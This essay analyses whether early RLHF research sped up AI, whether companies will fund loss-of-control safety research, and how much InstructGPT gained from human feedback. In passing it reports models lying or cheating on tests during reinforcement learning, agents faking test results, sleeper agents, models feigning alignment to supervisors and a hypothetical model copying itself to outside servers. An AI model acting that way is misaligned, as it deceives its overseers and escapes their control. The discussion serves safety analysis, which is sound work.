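Christiano added the figure of a few days in a footnote long after he wrote the post. The other three figures come from the discussion in early 2023. In the footnote he guessed that he had been among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, though not among the top ten, and that he had raised the pace of progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% comes to about four days. This estimate covers only his own share, not all of the early research.

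Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, partly because he was defining AI investment more narrowly. Habryka put total investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that the total could vary by about half depending on the year, and that the success of particular products explained about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to be worth $10 billion. Another commenter thought the totals were too high, because large companies could not hire fast enough to spend so much, and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies combined.

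Once Christiano understood the definition, he said he would probably accept the $10 billion figure, as an increase of 2% to 5%. He also corrected his earlier objection that if every important event in AI had so large an effect, the effects would add up to far more than the variation they were supposed to explain. When causes are independent, their variances add up, and variance is the square of the standard deviation. If annual investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

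Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT. Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring it one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, he estimated one to four weeks. Habryka thought that the new money would go more directly towards building human-level AI than most AI spending did, and guessed that this made it three to five times as harmful. Multiplying Christiano's range by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, which could explain the whole difference between their estimates. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously. He soon raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after Reuters reported that it had the fastest-growing user base of any consumer product.

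Habryka said that, besides the lost time, he worried most about the number of companies now trying to build powerful AI. Christiano agreed that this effect was probably more important than the lost time. Neither of them estimated its size.

### Whether someone else would have done it

The estimates for ChatGPT do not show how much harm the early research did. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks by his own figures. Christiano estimated a few days for his own part. Much of that gap comes from replaceability, meaning how soon someone else would have done the same work.

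Christiano thought that people would have noticed how good language models were eventually, and probably by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. If so, ChatGPT brought public excitement about chatbots forward by about 15 weeks. If that excitement adds, for example, $10 billion a year to AI investment, ChatGPT added about $2.9 billion in total. It would have added the full $10 billion every year only if nothing else could have caused the excitement. By the same reasoning, if another team would have had an equally good method ready by the time companies needed one, the early RLHF research hardly affected when ChatGPT or something like it appeared.

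Christiano's main example was John Schulman, who led the OpenAI team that developed ChatGPT (Manke, interview with Schulman for UC Berkeley). Christiano said Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and turned to language models because GPT-3 had been so successful. He thought Schulman would have built ChatGPT or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

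Schulman worked at the same company as the RLHF team, so his example is weak evidence of what would have happened elsewhere. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams at organizations with no close connection to Christiano's. He did not count Anthropic, because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He also pointed to the long wait between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put it at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years.

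DeepMind had its own RLHF assistants before ChatGPT came out, but it had also helped to write the 2017 paper and had hired Irving from OpenAI. The 2019 summarizer by Böhm and colleagues is a better example of independent work, although the 2017 paper had been public for two years by then. Akrour's group had used comparisons well before 2017, and someone would very probably have applied the idea to language models eventually. The size of the harm depends on whether that would have taken six months longer or three years, which is much harder to judge.

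Schulman thinks that with full hindsight, a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019, according to *John Schulman: ChatGPT Could Have Been Built in 2018*, a summary of an interview with him. If so little was needed, many groups could have done the work of OpenAI's researchers, as Christiano believed. But nobody built such a model in those years, so a feasible and valuable idea can evidently go unused for a long time, which supports Habryka's view.

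One commenter argued that the safety researchers achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if others would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He thought his team had steered the field away from a collection of makeshift fixes and towards a clean, flexible method with a reward that developers can change.

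But if the safety researchers were replaceable, their work did less good as well as less harm. If RLHF would have arrived two years later without them, they gave the harder alignment work a head start of two years at most. The defence therefore holds only if this head start helped safety more than it helped companies build dangerous systems. Christiano argued that losing an early week mattered little, because people did so little work to reduce the risks of AI in a week of 2018.

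Christiano also conceded that the head start had been less useful than he had hoped. Most of the methods meant to follow RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but was off by a factor of about 100. The researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and worked on ideas that suited small models in the meantime. He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work. As for the harm, he thought critics had a stronger case against safety researchers helping to train language models at all than against their work on RLHF.

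### Hidden faults and the comparison with imitation

Another objection is that RLHF might remove the visible symptoms of a fault in a model, leave the fault itself in place and make it harder to study. Raters can penalize only behaviour that looks bad to them, and some harmful behaviour looks fine. Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that developers want a system to learn not to make mistakes, but it may learn only not to make mistakes that people would find.

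Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF and study those. They can also train a model with weak judges and have stronger judges look for what the weak ones missed. Researchers can use this method to deliberately produce a model that misleads its supervisors, so he thought RLHF made realistic examples of the problem easier to create.

Some critics also feared that RLHF would give companies a false sense of security and keep them from looking for deeper solutions. Christiano thought this was too optimistic about what companies would do without RLHF. He expected them to adopt it a little later or use cruder fixes that covered up the same faults. This is a good reply to the claim that withholding RLHF would have forced companies to solve the underlying problem, but it gives no reason to expect that a company will keep searching for hidden faults once its model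 looks safe.

Critics also argued that RLHF is less safe than imitation. Christiano accepted the simplest argument for this, that a model that imitates people will not deliberately do things they would not do, while a model trained to earn reward may find creative and harmful ways of getting it. But he thought RLHF was probably no less safe when the models being compared were equally useful, though he was uncertain and wanted experiments to settle the question. That comparison is the relevant one for a company that wants a product of a certain quality and will find some way to make it. Christiano added that if RLHF did carry special risks, researchers would have a much better chance of avoiding them by studying the method than by hoping nobody would think of it.

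A commenter called Jozdien made a more elaborate case for the pretrained model. It has learned how real-world text tends to continue, which Jozdien considered a useful safeguard because it keeps the model's output close to what people might write. Jozdien worried that training the model to be polite, for example, might also change related behaviour in ways nobody can predict. Christiano pointed out that nearly all such changes also appear after supervised fine-tuning, so they are not specific to RLHF. He also argued that getting difficult work out of a pure text predictor might require prompting it for something like text written by a future superhuman AI, which he thought would be far more dangerous than having a model imitate people in a laboratory.

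The later essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives some support to each side. According to the essay, training on pure prediction looks increasingly unlikely to produce a misaligned model. The greater danger comes from large amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world, because gathering resources and power helps with almost any such task. Its author had earlier put the chance of a catastrophe from this at 20% to 25%. On this account, the length and nature of the tasks matter more than whether people supply the reward. RLHF on single chatbot answers, which is mostly what OpenAI did in 2022, is far from the most dangerous case.

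### Whether the harder problems became easier

Some critics thought that no method based on people rating an AI system's actions could ever align a very capable one, which would make RLHF a first step in the wrong direction. Christiano acknowledged that this objection, if true, would defeat most of his defence. He replied that almost all the expected difficulties appear only above human level, and that nobody knows how far above. He saw the chance that a system would learn to feign good behaviour despite simple countermeasures as an open question for experiments, and thought the existing arguments could justify putting it at 50% but not 90%.

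Leike has been more enthusiastic. When 80,000 Hours asked him in 2023 for the biggest successes in technical AI safety, he chose RLHF. He said that it had brought alignment to wider attention, and that its commercial impact had been good because it proved that such research had practical value. He was praising the effect that Habryka considered the main harm. In a May 2026 post, reproduced in traeai's *Jan Leike on X*, Leike recalled that when he started more than ten years earlier, perhaps a dozen people had worked on alignment, all as a side project. He wrote that RLHF on language models had made the work much more practical.

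Leike and Christiano are both judging research they helped carry out. Christiano wrote, about a different kind of risky experiment, that people tend to underestimate the dangers of their own work because they are attached to it and because those who choose to do it are the least worried. Leike and Christiano's account of the benefits therefore needs support from what researchers have since managed to do.

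In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported mixed progress in *Alignment is not solved*. Several models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning had lied or cheated on tests, which worried him enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo. Over the following months his colleagues found that simple changes to the training data greatly reduced the misbehaviour, as far as their imperfect tests could measure. This fits Christiano's claim that researchers make progress once they have a real system with a visible fault. But Leike still considered the problem of aligning systems whose actions people cannot understand unsolved. His team had spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise AI on hard tasks without clear right answers, and had made little progress. Christiano had hoped that early work on RLHF would help researchers reach these problems sooner.

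## Whether loss-of-control research will pay its own way: two predictions

OpenAI funded RLHF as safety research and kept funding it once it improved products. Optimists expect companies to fund more research on loss of control because it, too, will earn them money. Pessimists expect companies to pay for the safety that customers notice and to neglect work whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe.

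### The optimistic case

According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping them agree to do so together. The other is to reduce it through research, which optimists hope can bring it below zero.

Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, has promoted the term "alignment windfall" for work of this kind. A windfall is an investment that a company expects both to help align AI powerful enough to transform society and to raise the company's profits over the next 3 to 12 months. Alignment work that lowers profits over those months is a tax, even if it would pay off in five years.

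Elicit's first example is RLHF, which is expensive to set up but makes the model more valuable. Nathan Labenz, who volunteered to test an early, purely helpful version of GPT-4, found it "totally amoral". At one point it suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow down AI. OpenAI could hardly have sold that version, so the training that discouraged such answers helped both safety and sales.

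Another example is Elicit's own product, which splits a research task into small steps instead of giving it all to one large model. Customers stake their reputations on the results, so they value reasoning they can check. Small steps are also easier to supervise. Elicit has a commercial interest in this argument. Elicit also lists tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because a company that sells such tools profits from making them accurate.

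Companies can only pursue the windfalls they know about. Startups mostly look for improvements that will benefit them within a month or two, and a company that finds a windfall has a reason to keep it secret. Elicit therefore wants researchers to look for windfalls and publicize them. It also thinks that regulation and public awareness can create more of them, as when Volvo made crumple zones and airbags a selling point. A company known for safety may also find it easier to hire good researchers.

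Elicit's examples of taxes are less encouraging. An AI system that gathers resources or colludes with other systems may be worth more in the short term than one that does not. A company that cares only about how a model behaves under familiar conditions has no need to look for a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until something triggers it to do harm. These problems are much closer to loss of control than rude or violent chatbot answers are.

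*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues more broadly that the properties that make a system safe could also make it more capable. That would be better than an alignment tax of zero, which is usually treated as the best case. At the extreme, researchers would find a technique that removed the risk of extinction and improved performance so much that every competitor would need it. The essay's main evidence is RLHF, which the leading companies adopted because they needed it to compete. The essay concedes that RLHF is imperfect and probably will not work for much more capable systems, so RLHF is only an early example of what optimists hope to find.

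Commenters on the essay raised three objections. One commenter pointed out that raters usually reward helpful and harmless answers together. If a company told raters to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably become more useful to some customers, who often complain about refusals. RLHF as a whole can therefore make a model more commercially valuable even though training it to refuse dangerous requests makes it less so.

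Another objection was that the company might earn more by spending the money on something else. Suppose that a $10 million alignment project would bring in $15 million and that the same sum spent on making the model faster would bring in $25 million. The alignment project would make a profit, but the company would earn $10 million more by making the model faster.

The last objection was that an average can hide the cost that matters. Suppose nine alignment projects each earn a company $5 million, and a tenth, which is essential for preventing loss of control, costs it $30 million. Together the ten earn a net $15 million, so the average tax is negative, but the company can earn $45 million by skipping the tenth. Safe AI is still more expensive to build than dangerous AI. The authors accepted this point and replied that they were looking for techniques in which safety and performance cannot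 be separated.

*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* compares alignment with solar and wind power, which people dismissed for decades as expensive luxuries but which now cost less than fossil fuels in many regions. The comparison supports a more modest optimism, because prices fell through deliberate research, public policy and large-scale production, and somebody had to pay for clean energy long before it was the cheapest choice. RLHF also needed several years of research before it improved a commercial product.

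### Agents that customers do not trust

The optimistic case has become more persuasive now that companies sell agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A business may give an agent access to its files, accounts and customers. An agent is a defective product if it leaks personal data or writes the expected test results into its code instead of making the code work. Some optimists therefore think misalignment is the biggest obstacle to selling agents.

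Businesses do seem wary of AI agents. In a vendor-sponsored survey of 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025, 43% said they trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or to work outside their core business (Fortune, 2025). More than half of British firms say that an agent has "gone rogue" and affected their business or customers (Cawley, 2026). Business Standard (2026) reported that fear of such incidents is leading firms to limit what agents may do on their own.

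When a customer doesn't trust an agent with a task, the developer loses a sale. The research needed to earn that trust may also reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems. An agent that hides its cheating from a customer is a small-scale example of how a dangerous system might deceive its developer, so a method that detects one might also detect the other. The connection between what customers wanted and what safety researchers feared was weaker when RLHF was applied to chatbots.

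The surveys are weaker evidence for this last step. A manager may say that an agent has gone rogue when it has only misread an instruction and refunded the wrong customer. Better accuracy would fix that without any progress on deception. Companies that buy agents also notice only the failures that the agents don't hide.

Competition may also produce better tools for finding misbehaviour. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argued that the pressure to release new models gives companies a strong incentive to build tools for aligning them. One such tool is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery. A separate model scores the result. Leike has said that Petri gave his team its first measure of alignment that it could steadily improve. By this measure, misalignment fell sharply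 during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not at xAI, as the models became more capable. Rinehart warned that the trend might not continue with much more capable models.

Leike has the same reservation. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. If so, research that makes today's agents trustworthy enough to sell could leave the hardest problem unaddressed.

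### The pessimistic case

The pessimists' argument starts from a standard market failure. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that companies have less reason to prevent harm when it is spread over many people, comes late or is hard to trace. Much of the harm from AI falls on people who are neither its developers nor their customers. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival.

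The law could make companies pay for the harm they cause, but Bengio and colleagues are unsure how well existing rules will work. A victim may have to show which design choice caused the damage, even though the developer keeps much of the relevant information private. Responsibility may also be split among the company that trained the model, the one that built a product on it and the one that used the product.

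*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, quotes one anonymous expert who applied this reasoning to loss of control. Developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI able to automate the whole economy, but nobody could hold them liable if that AI caused human extinction, so they have reason to hurry and to spend too little on safety. The expert added that rivals' recklessness also endangers each developer's own employees. This gives those employees a personal reason to want the whole industry to be careful, but no single company can make that happen.

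*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains more precisely which risks a market will neglect. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, sorts accidents by size and frequency and by whether they hurt customers or outsiders. The table gives Trout's examples.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows bad advice from a chatbot | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted text |
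| Rare, with damage above $100 million | A coding agent puts a bug into a major platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes |

Competition is best at preventing small accidents that hurt customers. AI models often state false information as fact, which discourages businesses from using them for important work, so a company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. The runaway model in the last cell is a loss of control, and because it has no customers yet, preventing such an accident would do little to win sales. A startup that must grow quickly to keep its investors has more urgent worries.

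A company also can't lose more than it has, so the threat of a larger judgment doesn't affect it. Legal scholars call a firm judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims. Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover. Using figures from 2025, Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but many startups could not.

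Trout used to see developers' inability to pay for all the harm they might cause as the industry's main problem, but now considers the race for market share and other distortions at least as important. Trout suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same if they had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash for accidents. But losing control of a powerful AI system could cost more than the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, which is about $1.1 trillion, and no developer could pay for damage on that scale.

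Rare accidents also give companies little to learn from. A developer whose chatbot gives bad advice receives complaints, finds the cause and can see whether the complaints stop. But a developer that underestimates the chance of losing control may do well for years and conclude that it was right. Its first serious accident may then be so bad that it has no chance to correct the mistake.

AI companies' concern for their reputation might protect the public where liability does not. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, and its profits suffered. AI companies have reason to fear something similar. But a company's rivals share the benefit of its spending to prevent such an accident and the risk of its doing too little, so each company will do less than they would collectively want.

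Trout argues that exploratory safety research has large spillovers and that a company must pay for it long before knowing whether it will succeed. Trout counts RLHF and the methods that followed it among the incremental improvements that companies make readily, but that description fits RLHF after 2022 better than the uncertain work of 2017. Companies paid generously to refine the method once they knew it worked, which is not evidence that they would pay for the next uncertain idea.

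As a remedy, Trout proposes requiring developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialized insurer that would also pay for safety research. Because this insurer would cover every company's losses, it would gain from research that helped any of them. Trout concedes that even this insurer could not be expected to fund entirely new ways of building AI that were unrelated to its clients' products.

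Some research could even reduce sales. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies may avoid studying or publicizing problems that would put off customers or attract regulators. A study showing that a popular model deceives its users might be more valuable to the public than to the company that sells it. But the same paper criticizes companies for concentrating on theoretical risks and neglecting harm from products already in use, which is nearly the opposite of what the pessimists predict.

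### When alignment becomes product development

Jessica Dai suggests in The Gradient that the market may change what researchers mean by alignment. Dai thinks most people at OpenAI are genuinely interested in the technology and its effects on society, and are not there only to get rich. But OpenAI and Anthropic need products that sell, and Dai argues that this often turns alignment work into "product development in disguise". RLHF resembles a focus group, in which a company asks people which version of a product they prefer.

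According to Dai, the values of a generally useful chatbot are easier to describe than values that would prevent a catastrophe. Training on preferences also rewards a model for sounding good. For example, Anthropic trained Claude partly by asking which of two replies implied that the AI wanted only what was good for humanity, and a model can learn to give that impression without having that aim.

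If Dai is right, companies could spend more and more on alignment without making a catastrophe any less likely, and no one could tell this from their budgets. Dai finds it too much of a coincidence that the main directions of alignment research are so well suited to building better products. The history of RLHF partly counters this suspicion. Christiano chose the method for safety reasons, before there was a chatbot to sell, though commercial interest may well explain why companies developed it so much further than debate or Christiano's other ambitious schemes.

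Dai's argument also does not show that profitable research is useless for safety. A seat belt that helps to sell a car still protects the driver. Whether RLHF protects anyone from loss of control is a technical question, and its commercial success is not evidence either way.

### Tsoy's model of who pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses game theory to work out how much safety companies would buy in a simplified market. One provider sells access to a language model, and at least two competing firms use it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies then lose money through fines or damage to their reputations. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model. The companies make their choices in this order:

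1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency separately negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot.
4. Each agency decides how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

Every company tries to make as much profit as possible and anticipates how the others will respond. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

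a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the number of training examples the provider uses, and k is the number the agency adds. In the cost, b covers accidents that more training would prevent, and a covers everything else. The number β sets how quickly training reduces accidents. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, which makes the provider's general examples less effective than the agency's own. Each agency benefits from the provider's examples and its own, but not from those of other agencies.

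An agency adds examples until the next one would cost as much as it saves. If λ is the price of an example and A is the profit that the agency gains when its unit cost falls by one, it aims for a total safety level, k + n^ρ, of

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

If the provider has already reached that level, the agency adds nothing.

Competition makes A large. An agency with lower costs can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The agency counts the sales it takes as a gain, but they add nothing to the industry's total profits. Each agency therefore buys more safety than would maximize their combined profits.

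Suppose five agencies offer close substitutes, at 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, and β is 1. An agency then gains about 3.7 times as much from a cut in its own costs as the whole industry does. The safety level depends on the square root of this ratio, so it is about 1.9 times the level that would maximize combined profits. It is also about 9% above the level that would be best for companies and consumers together, by Tsoy's first measure of welfare. With only two agencies, it would never exceed that level.

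Here, "too much" safety means more than is best by Tsoy's first measure of welfare, which leaves out any harm to consumers that the companies do not pay for. An appendix includes this harm, and the best level of safety is then higher if training can prevent most of the accidents.

The provider has the opposite problem. Its training benefits all the agencies, but it keeps only part of that benefit, depending on how well it bargains. If it charges a flat subscription, keeps half of the gain from each deal and has a ρ of 0.5, it will use only a quarter of the examples that would maximize combined profits. The agencies would be better off paying it to use more, but none of them offers to because each negotiates alone.

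In this example, the chatbots are no less safe as a result, because the agencies do the training that the provider left out. But together they pay five times for work that the provider could have done once. If the agencies add no training, the provider alone determines how safe the chatbots are. It may then do too little, or it may do more than is best for the industry if the agencies compete fiercely and it can charge them enough for the advantage.

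Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If a regulator moves some existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost and nobody spends more on safety. New liability increases safety spending when training can prevent most accidents.

### How far the model applies to loss of control

Tsoy studies toxic output, misuse and misinformation and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. In the model, Tsoy assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as companies add training examples. Nobody has data of that kind for loss of control, which has never happened, so applying the model to it needs a separate argument.

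A business that uses an unreliable agent pays for many of the agent's mistakes, as the travel agency does, and loses customers if its competitors use better agents. Tsoy's result then suggests that competition could produce a lot of spending on reliability, as the optimists expect.

A catastrophe that falls on outsiders is different because the agencies would bear very little of its cost, so b in the formula would be small compared with the total harm. If β is 1 and the agencies bear only 1% of the cost of an accident, they aim for a tenth of the safety level they would choose if they bore all of it. The competition for customers that pushed safety spending up would also be missing, because a traveller wouldn't change agencies over the chance that the chatbot's developer might one day lose control of a different model.

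The provider's problem would remain and would probably be worse. An agency pays a higher fee for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but the billions of people who would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe pay the provider nothing, and no agency would have a reason to make up for what the provider left undone.

### A simple funding rule

A simple rule, offered here only as an illustration, shows where the two predictions separate. A firm that cares only about profit funds a safety project if

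product gain + its own share of the avoided harm > cost + alignment tax

The product gain is the extra profit from a better product. The avoided harm is the damage the project is expected to prevent, counting only the part the firm would have borne. The cost is what the firm spends on the research, and the tax is what it loses by using the result, for instance through a slower model or a later release. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the difficulty of adding a technique to existing training as part of the tax.

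The next table applies the rule to two invented projects. The first resembles RLHF. The second lowers the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.9% and does nothing else. That reduction is worth $2 billion (0.1% of $2 trillion). The firm is worth $100 billion and would lose all of it in the catastrophe, so it would bear 5% of the harm.

| In millions of dollars | RLHF-like project | Catastrophe project |
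|---|---|---|
| Product gain | 100 | 0 |
| Harm avoided, for everyone | 50 | 2,000 |
| Harm avoided, for the firm | 10 | 100 |
| Cost | 20 | 80 |
| Alignment tax | 5 | 50 |
| Net result for the firm | +85 | −30 |
| Net result for everyone, including the firm | +125 | +1,870 |

The firm funds the first, RLHF-like project and rejects the second, although the second is worth about 15 times as much to the world. It would fund the first even if it ignored the harm, because the product gain alone is four times the cost and tax. We therefore can't infer from this decision how much the firm cares about safety.

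Several changes can reverse the second decision. If researchers reduce the tax from $50 million to $10 million, the firm comes out $10 million ahead. It gains the same $10 million if the tax stays at $50 million but the same work makes agents reliable enough to bring in another $40 million. Optimists expect changes like these to become common. A public grant of more than $30 million would also reverse the decision. A stricter liability law would not, because the firm already expects to lose everything it has.

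Other changes make the project less attractive. If the firm thinks the catastrophe is half as likely as it really is, its share of the avoided harm falls to $50 million and its loss grows to $80 million. When researchers and computing power are scarce, the firm may pass over even a project that would earn $10 million, since the RLHF-like project earns $85 million for much less money.

The rule leaves out motives other than profit. A founder who fears human extinction may accept a loss of $30 million, particularly if investors allow it. That concern can also be profitable, because a company that takes safety seriously may attract researchers who would otherwise work elsewhere. If the catastrophe project saved the firm $40 million in hiring costs, it would pass the test without changing the product.

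### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect companies to spend more on alignment as AI products become more valuable, so a growing budget supports neither prediction. Spending on projects like the second one in the table is more useful evidence. Optimists expect companies to study failures that customers never see, such as a model that behaves well in every ordinary use but would resist being shut down. Pessimists expect most of the money to go to failures that lead to complaints or lost sales.

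The two predictions also differ on what companies will give up for safety. If a developer finds signs of a danger that its customers have not noticed, pessimists expect it to release the model on schedule unless someone forces it to wait. Optimists expect safety and commercial goals to conflict less often as research reduces how much safety work delays or weakens products. They would be wrong if making a model safe still usually required long delays and a weaker product.

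Another test would be what companies cut if investors gave them less money. A company that saw loss-of-control research as part of its product would cut it about as much as other product work, while one that saw it as a cost would cut it first.

All of these observations are harder to interpret because research that earns nothing today may simply be early. RLHF took about five years to go from a paper on simulated robots and Atari games to ChatGPT. But optimists should be able to name lines of loss-of-control research that had no commercial use a few years ago and that companies now fund because customers want the results. Pessimists expect the unprofitable research to stay unprofitable, and to matter more as AI systems get better at hiding their failures from customers.

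## How much human feedback added to the value of chat products

After releasing GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI built a better pretrained model, used imitation and RLHF to make it follow instructions, adapted it to conversation and put it on a free website as ChatGPT. Habryka gave RLHF most of the credit for the result and Christiano gave it little, but both were arguing from a few informal comparisons. The InstructGPT experiment is a better starting point because all its models began as GPT-3, so a better pretrained model cannot explain the differences between them.

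### What InstructGPT gained

OpenAI used a screening test to choose the contractors for InstructGPT. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs of answers to compare for training the reward model.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on requests from customers they had excluded from the training data. The contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 also received a carefully written prompt with worked examples. Two researchers each spent an hour writing candidates for that prompt, and the team used the one whose answers the reward model scored highest.

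Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the models had not just learned the tastes of a few people. The choice of training data mattered too. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and InstructGPT beat the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. Those collections consist largely of tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as classification, whereas about 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

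On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the training mostly made the model more obedient. It wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, about the same amount with no such request, and much more when asked to be offensive. It also gave shoplifting tips when asked.

This training took little computing. GPT-3 needed 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). The largest InstructGPT model needed 60, about 1.6% as much, and the version trained only by imitation needed 4.9. These figures leave out the contractors' work. OpenAI described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because so little computing and data could not have taught it many new ones.

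### How much came from imitation

The 85% figure reflects both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues do not divide the gain between them, but their other results allow an estimate. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons with a baseline that appears to be the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. The Bradley–Terry formula converts each win rate into a gap between two models' scores. Subtracting the gap for 73.4% from the gap for 85% leaves the part of the gain due to supervised fine-tuning.

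| Comparison | Win rate of the first model | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT and GPT-3 | 85% | 1.7 |
| InstructGPT and the supervised model | 73.4% | 1.0 |
| The supervised model and GPT-3 (implied) | 67% | 0.7 |

By this method, supervised fine-tuning supplied about two-fifths of the gain and RLHF about three-fifths.

The FLAN and T0 results provide a check, because the researchers compared both models with the baseline and with InstructGPT. Adding the gaps predicts that InstructGPT would beat FLAN 87% of the time and T0 88% of the time, about nine percentage points too high in each case. The measured gaps were only about two-thirds of the predicted ones. If the same was true of GPT-3, the two steps together were worth about 2.6, of which imitation supplied 1.6, or about three-fifths. A fair estimate of imitation's share is therefore 40% to 60%.

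Even this range may overstate RLHF's contribution. Contractors wrote almost nine-tenths of the prompts used for imitation, while customers supplied four-fifths of the prompts used for rankings and all of those used for reinforcement learning. The test also used customers' prompts, so the later steps had more relevant data. The contractors' example answers to their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens, which is little help in training a model to write stories and advertisements. On the other hand, the researchers used the reward model to choose the best version of the supervised model, so the baseline had already benefited from human preferences.

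The evidence that RLHF itself made the difference is stronger for the gain in truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that often draw false answers based on popular misconceptions. In one version of the test, 25% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 27% of the supervised model's and 69% of InstructGPT's. The size of the gain depended heavily on the prompt's wording, but with every wording the researchers tried, most or all of the gain came after supervised fine-tuning.

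### What the training cost in other abilities

The next table shows InstructGPT's alignment tax and how much of the loss Ouyang and colleagues recovered by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning. The scores are for the 175-billion-parameter models, which were given worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between rows.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | RLHF alone | RLHF with original training text |
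|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

For every answer the model wrote during reinforcement learning, it also trained on eight passages from GPT-3's original data, which doubled the training time.

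A heavier penalty for drift did not work as well. In tests on the smallest model, raising β to 100 times its usual value did not recover all the lost performance and sharply reduced the reward. The penalty probably falls short because it applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts. If customers rarely ask for translations, it does nothing directly to preserve that ability, whereas the original training text covers a much wider range of material.

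The final InstructGPT model still performed worse than GPT-3 on some benchmarks. On DROP, with no worked examples in the prompt, it scored 15.2, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. Training on human demonstrations alone had already lowered the score to 15.8, so RLHF was not the main cause of that loss.

### Comparing post-training with a larger model

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such gains by the increase in training compute that would have the same effect. If a model with some improvement does as well as one without it that was trained with five times the compute, the improvement has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

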